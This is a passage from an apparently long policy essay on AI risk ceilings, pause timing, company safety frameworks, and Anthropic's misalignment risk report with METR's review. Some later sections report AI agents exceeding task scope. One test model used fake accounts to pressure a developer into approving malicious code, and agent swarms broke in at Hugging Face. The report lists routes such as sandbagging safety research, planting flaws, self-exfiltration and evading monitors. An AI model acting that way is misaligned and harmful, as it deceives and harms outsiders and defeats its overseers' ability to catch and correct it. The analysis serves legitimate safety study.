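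The 1 percent is an average. The group expects less danger early in the takeoff and more at the end, so a limit on any single month would have to be higher than 1 percent. Even the average is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures in US aviation. Lifland and colleagues call their threshold "enormously high" but say that meeting it might still be extremely difficult.

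### Combining a ceiling with a deadline

A company can meet a strict ceiling more easily with unlimited time, but a rival limits how long it can take. The group estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Gan's model treats the industry as one lab and covers the same takeoff as the group's example, with capability rising from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and its AI models speed up the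 research that produces their successors.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues as long as the existing model runs. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

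The amount that a month of research adds to S is unknown. Gan calls it the productivity of safety research and sets it to 1 at the level that fits the group's example. At that level, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard with the usual 5 percent of the lab's compute, and about 21 percent with all of it. Twenty times the compute gives less than three times the learning because of diminishing returns.

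The minimum time needed for safety research then follows in a few steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so a takeover would follow within about 11 days on average.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The final model's hazard has to fall by a factor of 57, which takes 5.84 halvings.
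3. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the takeoff at full speed and 12 of delay.

The lab therefore has enough time if productivity is at the fitted level. At half that level, the research would take more than 34 months, and the lab could not keep both promises on any schedule. The break-even productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted level.

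Meeting that minimum isn't enough, because the lab also has to develop the AI. Gan's solution is for the lab to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. By then the lab has four times as much compute, so capability research that would have needed half of its compute a year earlier needs only an eighth. The rest goes to safety research. The lab can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

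The 13 percent figure understates the plan's burden, because customers get nothing for 30 months. The loss looks small over five years only because AI services grow so fast that, at full speed, five years of them are worth almost 14 times as much as two years. A company would need a lot of outside funding to survive 30 months without customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted level, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research would also leave a risk of 8 percent, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

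The productivity Gan's plan needs depends on both promises. Under the same formulas, a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company would raise the minimum time from 17.2 to 19.3 months and the required productivity from 0.69 to about 0.77. If the ceiling stayed at 1.6 percent and the rival allowed only six months of delay, the plan would need a productivity of 0.91.

The low final risk comes from this particular plan. A ceiling alone guarantees very little, because a company may run at the limit every month. Over 30 months at 0.0492, the cumulative risk is 77 percent, slightly worse than going at full speed. A regulator who wants to limit the total should set a budget for cumulative risk, which companies would gradually use up.

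### Where the numbers come from

Five of the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 40 percent risk with assessors and a ceiling, the year of delay and the three companies. Gan chose other inputs as illustrations, including how compute is divided and how it grows.

The productivity of safety research is calculated from the group's guesses, although it looks more like a measurement than the other quantities do. Gan treated the group's regime as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive research would have to be for that pause to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A productivity of at least 0.57 therefore means that safety research must work at least 57 percent as well as the group guessed.

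Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates ranged from 5 to 10 percent. Gan checked the effect of a lower starting risk and found that the required productivity doesn't change, because the ceiling falls with the hazard. If the ceiling instead stays at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the minimum time for safety research drops from 17.2 to about 10.5 months.

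Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the final capability level is reached, and that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, the plan needs productivity above the fitted level.

### What each rule holds constant

A ceiling keeps the monthly hazard at or below a limit and lets the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as the group's example implies, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under rules about compute shares or waiting periods, the dates on which capabilities arrive don't depend on how well safety research works, so the risk varies instead.

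| Rule | What it holds constant | What varies | If safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | Maximum hazard per month | Delay | Development stalls |
| Minimum compute shares | Dates of progress | Risk | Risk rises by 5.4 points |
| Waiting period before models can do AI research | Dates of progress | Risk | Risk rises by 16.8 points |
| 12-month pause at the start | Dates of progress | Risk | Risk falls by 4.7 points |

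The figures in the last column are for versions of the rules that delay some capability level by up to a year. Slower development raises the risk in two of the rows because people spend longer with each dangerous model and learn nothing from the extra time. The waiting period does worst because it adds that time late, when the models are most dangerous. The early pause helps even without learning, because compute builds up during the pause and lets the lab pass through the dangerous levels faster afterward. This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If rapid jumps in capability are more dangerous, the built-up compute could make the pause harmful.

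A ceiling can also raise the total risk. At half the fitted productivity, the risk is 6.6 points higher than at full speed, because the lab spends many more months close to the limit.

The AI Futures Project has since put more effort into rules that control timing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the disclosures, and that capability research use no more than 15 percent of the compute. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027, which they think is probably too short a delay to prevent a takeover.

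The waiting periods that companies are considering would gain less time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Besides these estimates of the time gained, a regulator would need to know what safety researchers could do with it.

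A company can also reduce risk without delaying anything, by moving compute from its customers to safety research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), finds that this lowers a 75 percent risk to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent, within a fixed budget for lost services. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered risk by less than one additional percentage point. If these findings are right, a company can substantially reduce risk before it gives up any of its lead.

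### Slowing down before the limit

This month's hazard is a poor guide to whether a pause is worthwhile. A pause teaches researchers something that makes all later development safer, so its value depends mainly on how much danger is still ahead. In Gan's model, the value of a short pause, per month, is

(share of later hazard removed by a month of research × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting.

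At the start of the takeoff, the remaining hazard totals 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent risk. A month of research at the usual rate removes 8.6 percent of it (8.3 percent after compounding), and waiting adds almost no risk because the current model is weak. A one-month pause therefore lowers the total risk from 75 to about 72 percent. But the monthly hazard at the start is only about a tenth of the ceiling, so the ceiling gives the company no immediate reason to pause.

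If development continues at full speed, the hazard reaches the ceiling in month 13. Less than three months later, a pause with safety research at its usual rate starts to do more harm than good, because the model in use is already so dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. A company that waits to pause until the hazard reaches the ceiling will have missed the best time. Pausing for a year at the start and giving the capability researchers' compute to safety research would reduce the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

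This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. The disagreement is about how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. If its productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start Gan's year-long pause moves to month 9. Waiting until then lowers the final risk by only three more points. The burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists would make a late pause more attractive.

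*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the group's own blog, compares stopping only when a model looks dangerous to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover would start slowing down immediately, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, while developing better risk assessment. A company that is already slowing down is also more believable to its rivals than one that promises to stop later.

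Westover criticizes a rule that blocks individual models from deployment, which is narrower than the August proposal. Assessors who judged everything a company does could count weak security or a reckless training plan as part of the risk. They could also look more than a month ahead, which would solve part of the braking problem.

### How long a rival allows

American companies could use the year of delay to improve their security. If they race ahead with poor security instead, China may steal their most capable models soon after they build them.

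The group would tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so it probably requires an international agreement.

A single company has the same problem with its domestic competitors. Irving (2026) argues for a conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company stops capability research, moves its researchers to safety and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't stop too. It can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. But Irving admits that the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

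Under the treatment threshold, a conditional pause can be worthwhile when an ordinary one is not. If the company with a 5 percent risk pauses alone, at a cost of 1 percent of L (the loss from a catastrophe), it only breaks even. If its rivals join and the pause removes half of the risk, it gains 1.5 percent of L. Suppose a short trial pause costs 0.1 percent of L and has a 20 percent chance of persuading the rivals to join a full pause. The expected gain is 0.3 percent of L, three times the cost of the trial.

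### What would justify 1 percent

Lifland and colleagues offered 1 percent as an example and didn't derive it from the harms of continuing and stopping development. Their method is closer to the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule than to the doctor's threshold. It gives a limit that companies might be able to meet, whether or not the remaining risk is worth taking.

Suppose first that skipping a month of development would remove that month's risk entirely. A threshold of 1 percent then implies that the month's development is worth 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, each company's work would have to be worth $100,000 a month to every American, and three companies' work would have to be worth $300,000.

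The lives AI could save don't justify a ceiling of 1 percent a month. About 5 million people die each month, or 0.065 percent of humanity. Even if the AI would prevent all of those deaths, a month's delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the 80 million expected from a 1 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who also counts future generations would set the ceiling even lower.

Suppose instead that waiting a month only makes later development safer. If the loss from waiting is 0.065 percent of L and the wait removes 8.3 percent of the risk, the threshold is 0.065/8.3, or about 0.8 percent. This is close to the group's number, but it applies to all the remaining risk, because what researchers learn in that month makes every later model safer. With a remaining risk of 42 percent, companies should pause at once.

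The best argument for a limit as high as 1 percent a month is that the alternative could be worse. If American companies stopped and a rival then ran a full-speed takeoff with a 75 percent risk, going ahead at 42 percent would be better for everyone, even if the rival's victory did no other harm. But the same argument would justify up to about 2.5 percent a month per company, since three companies at that level reach 75 percent in 18 months. The argument also fails if the rival is willing to wait. If the two countries could reduce the total risk to 10 percent by slowing down together, going ahead at 42 percent would be right only if the harm from waiting exceeded 32 percent of L. A ceiling of 1 percent a month is therefore defensible, at most, as a temporary limit for a country that can't get its rivals to slow down.

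## Thresholds in company frameworks and law

The monthly ceiling is only a proposal. As of late 2026, the rules most likely to stop a frontier model are in developers' safety frameworks, public documents that explain how companies look for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. A few laws refer to these frameworks. Almost all of the frameworks' thresholds describe what a model can do.

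### Risk first, then capability

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or something else. A month later, Koessler and colleagues argued that companies should start with a risk limit and use it mainly to set their capability thresholds.

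Starting with a limit on risk lets a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. It also keeps the company from committing to a particular safeguard too early, because any measure that keeps risk under the limit is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the limit, but they want companies to start experimenting without waiting for regulators.

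Companies have since written many capability thresholds without first stating a risk limit. The same capability can carry very different risks depending on the safeguards. In the invented example of ten groups trying to make a biological weapon, the same AI help added 0.4 percentage points of risk a year without safeguards and 0.04 when safeguards kept it from nine of the groups. An outsider who knows only the capability threshold can't tell which of these risks the company would accept.

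In 2018, Google promised to go ahead with an AI application that carried a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one. Google did not say how it would measure the benefits or the harms.

### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

An OECD discussion of AI thresholds warned against copying the limits used in aviation and nuclear power, where a company might otherwise look for a number.

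The US aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If a company counted calendar hours, the limit would be strict, allowing about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. If it added up the hours run by all its agents, a company with a million agents working around the clock could expect almost nine catastrophes a year and still meet the limit.

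Britain limits the risk of death that a nuclear plant may pose to an individual member of the public to 1 in 10,000 per year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. The same limit applied to extinction would allow a 0.01 percent chance of it each year, or 800,000 expected deaths annually.

Limits in other industries also reflect who is exposed. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, but nobody could reduce their exposure to an AI catastrophe by living farther away.

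Koessler and colleagues list three choices that a threshold borrowed from elsewhere cannot settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. The treatment threshold gives a method for making the first two. For the third, NICE's panel added a margin to its statin cut-off, and an AI regulator would have to decide whether such a margin should raise or lower its own threshold.

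### What each company would stop for

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and had changed it four more times by July. The table uses the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Later versions of those four may differ.

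| Company and version | What it would stop or delay | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and release, under two conditions that depend on competitors | A doubling in the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at "High" capability until safeguards are ready; development at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate ones | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
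| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Release at a critical capability level until its reviewers approve a safety case | No limit on the probability of harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Release if a model gives significant help toward a catastrophic scenario; development if it would uniquely enable one | No limit on the probability of harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release if the model fails certain tests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 test cases |

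None of the five frameworks gives a probability of catastrophe above which the company would stop. OpenAI's figures define how bad a harm has to be to count as severe, but set no limit on its probability.

xAI's numbers look most like a risk threshold, but they measure how a model behaves on a test. A model that answers 1 in 20 dangerous questions may give little protection against someone who keeps rephrasing. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would work 64 percent of the time. Whether an answer then leads to an attack depends on the attacker's skill and materials, which the test doesn't measure.

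Meta's condition for stopping development requires that its model "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't meet this condition, even if it makes the attack possible for many more people. This is the baseline problem again, and it means the least careful company can affect whether other companies' models meet their thresholds.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in December 2025. The grades, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, use 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would have scored 54 percent.

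Meta scored 22 percent on defining how much risk is tolerable, OpenAI scored 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored under 10. No company combined the severity of a harm with its probability. The graders also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. A company with a poor document could still behave carefully, but an outsider could not predict when it would stop.

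### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A capability threshold can need almost as much judgement as a risk estimate. Anthropic has one for AI that automates research and development, because such AI could quickly produce all the other dangerous capabilities. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even faster acceleration.

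Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. If more compute and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold scale-up each year, doubled progress would produce an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9) in one year. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a similar measure for "Critical" capability, but sets it at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Neither company derives its figure from a stated level of risk.

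Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. If the contribution of human researchers fell by half and AI made up the difference, Anthropic would not have crossed its threshold, although it would depend on AI for half of its progress. Anthropic reasons that the two trends might keep canceling out, in which case no runaway acceleration would follow.

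In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 10, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that this is compatible with a document dated November 9, which concluded with some uncertainty that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

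Using forecasts lets a company act earlier, since benchmark results show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. But it also makes the decision harder to check. The evaluation group METR, which saw Anthropic's unredacted August figures, calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Outsiders can dispute a figure like that, but few people can dispute some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company has not published them.

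Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits instead to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. These goals include security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. The threshold is closer to a medical testing threshold than a treatment threshold, because crossing it leads mainly to more evidence and stronger precautions.

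### When Anthropic would delay

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise because it thought a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

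Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

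Both promises make sense under the treatment threshold *c*/(*r*L), because in either case a delay removes a large share of the risk. A company with a clear lead can stop without a rival immediately taking its place. When a company's rivals are all careful already, its own model is the main danger.

Anthropic's two promises leave out the cases between them. If rivals would carry on, and a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk and have downsides equal to 1 percent of L, the threshold is 10 percent. A company that put the risk at 15 percent should then pause alone. Neither promise covers this case, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such situations. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

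The demand for clear or strong evidence about rivals raises the bar further, as a demand for near-certainty did with blood thinners.

Neither promise seems to have applied in late 2026. No company had much of a lead, and after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it would have been hard to find strong evidence that every competitor had contained the danger.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other companies' models are, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks. A treatment threshold requires this comparison, but the policy doesn't commit the company to measuring risks and benefits on the same scale.

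### What the law adds

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers based on capabilities for each major risk, and they may add risk estimates to these tiers. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

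Signatories must then explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must act first, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The code requires a decision rule but lets each company set the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

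California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for the probability. Anthropic's policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" for far worse outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence.

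A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. The law penalizes companies for breaking their commitments but doesn't specify what they must commit to, so it gives them a reason to stay vague. This incentive matters more than the size of the fine. A prosecutor could easily show that a company had exceeded a published limit of 1 percent, but would struggle to show that an argument for safety wasn't "strong".

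### The calls to slow down in 2026

The employees of frontier AI companies who signed July's open letter asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. A government would need such tools to enforce any threshold.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in the September essay. AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not give a probability for this scenario.

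Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", a phrase vague enough that two people who agree with it could still set probability limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

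The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Any new frontier model triggers the wait, whatever its estimated risk. An inspector can verify this trigger fairly easily, but a safe model has to wait as long as a dangerous one unless the agency extends the dangerous model's wait.

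Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the wait would give humanity 84 more days over six more generations of models. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not its rivals do the same. Anthropic would answer that a longer pause by one company might not delay the outcome at all. They disagree about *r*, the share of the risk that a pause removes, and a lower estimate of the danger wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

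Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see the delays as very costly.

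### A power to block "unacceptable" risk

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models that "present unacceptable risks", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

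Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law that would cover companies that develop models with more than 10^25 operations of training compute and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its standard for which models are too dangerous is much less precise than these thresholds. An agency could act if a risk assessment found that a company's models, as deployed, posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards.

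One evaluator might call a 0.1 percent risk significant, while another might reserve the word for 5 percent. Under one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against overreach, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It would need a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator, or a flaw in how they did the assessment. Whoever wrote the assessment would therefore choose the threshold as well as estimate the risk. Anthropic expects companies to shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would stop a company from picking its own threshold, but the threshold would still depend on which evaluator was assigned.

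The remedies include fines, bans on deploying further models, and limits on access to models already in use, but none of them would halt a training run.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company could gain from rules that keep competitors in their current positions. This is a good argument for having someone else choose the limit, though not for having no limit. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this concern by giving a role to outside evaluators and a government agency.

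### Numbers or capability triggers

The best argument for capability triggers is still that someone can test for them, whereas Koessler and colleagues call current risk estimates highly unreliable. A test also leaves a company less room to reach the answer it wants.

The advantage shrinks as the capabilities become broader. Anthropic's automated-research threshold required a forecast, a judgement about causes and two revisions in five months. Once a model crosses a trigger, companies must still judge risk to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" at that stage and admits that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is.

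A published number would make some of those differences visible. Outsiders would more easily notice a company raising its limit from 1 to 3 percent than accepting slightly weaker arguments each year. They could also add up the risks across capabilities or companies. They might still have reason to doubt a company's estimate of its own risk, but without a stated limit, even a trustworthy estimate can't show whether the company should stop.

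Companies could use both capability and risk thresholds, much as Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024. When a model crossed a capability threshold, several outside evaluators would estimate the risk, and the company would compare their estimates with a limit it had already published. The company would also have to say in advance how it would combine the estimates, because otherwise it could choose the method that gave the answer it wanted. Suppose the limit is 1 percent a year and three equally credible evaluators estimate 0.2, 1 and 6 percent. The median is 1 percent, exactly at the limit, but the mean is 2.4 percent. The treatment formula should use the mean, because expected losses depend on the average probability.

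## Anthropic's low-risk finding and METR's review

A published risk limit is only useful if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August, is one of the most detailed public attempts to do this. It covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026. The two most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways, or pursues goals, that its developers did not intend.

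### What "low" meant

The harm Anthropic assessed is mostly indirect. A model with wide access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or deliberately sabotage it, plant flaws in code or in training data for a future model to exploit, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

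Anthropic divided the risk by type of misalignment. For each type, it considered roughly how likely the misalignment was, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards were to fail.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from past behavior | High, since it has happened | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very low | Severe by definition | Somewhat low |
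| Unknown, severe, limited to certain situations | Low, with harm included | Rated together with likelihood | Low |

A phrase like "very low" can't be multiplied by other probabilities until someone gives it a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns numbers to such phrases, and uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10 percent. Suppose one reader takes Anthropic's "very low" to mean 1 percent and another takes it to mean 10 percent. If safeguards fail 40 percent of the time and every failure leads to catastrophe, the first reader gets a risk of 0.4 percent and the second gets 4 percent. A company that had promised to pause above 1 percent would pause only on the second reading.

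Anthropic's ratings are also hard to compare over time, because they show that the estimated risk rose but not by how much. Anthropic rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". For Mythos Preview, it called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The August rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

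### The evidence behind the rating

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that none occurred only if models can't hide misbehavior.

Anthropic had several other reasons for its low-risk finding. Its earlier, similarly trained models had shown no severe misalignment in most situations. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behavior was easy to spot, although Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the break-in at Hugging Face. It believed its alignment tests worked even when a model identified a situation as a possible test. It also thought a model would need several attempts to do serious damage, that many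 of them would take place on monitored systems, and that staff would probably catch at least one. Finally, the models did not seem capable enough to carry out a plan to do such damage.

When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This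 fits Anthropic's view that the known misalignment is mostly excessive zeal for the assigned task, but it also means the model was willing to deceive an outsider to complete a test.

A company has some freedom to interpret such incidents leniently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

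A safeguard can also be missing for a long time before anyone accounts for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who estimated the risk during those months assuming that the filters covered every chat would have estimated it too low. The risk report covers biological weapons separately, but the same mistake could affect its other risk estimates.

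Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further disclosures from the same document that bear directly on misalignment. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reassuring text, which makes the monitors that read it less useful.

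### Why METR agreed

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

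Their reason for this conclusion determines how long it holds. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 5 percent. A company with a 1 percent limit would go from a tenth of that limit to five times it in one model generation, and its alignment test results might not change.

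A company could therefore rely on METR's verdict when deciding about the models of July 2026, but not their successors. By November, Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.2.

The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could have missed anything it wrongly left out. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

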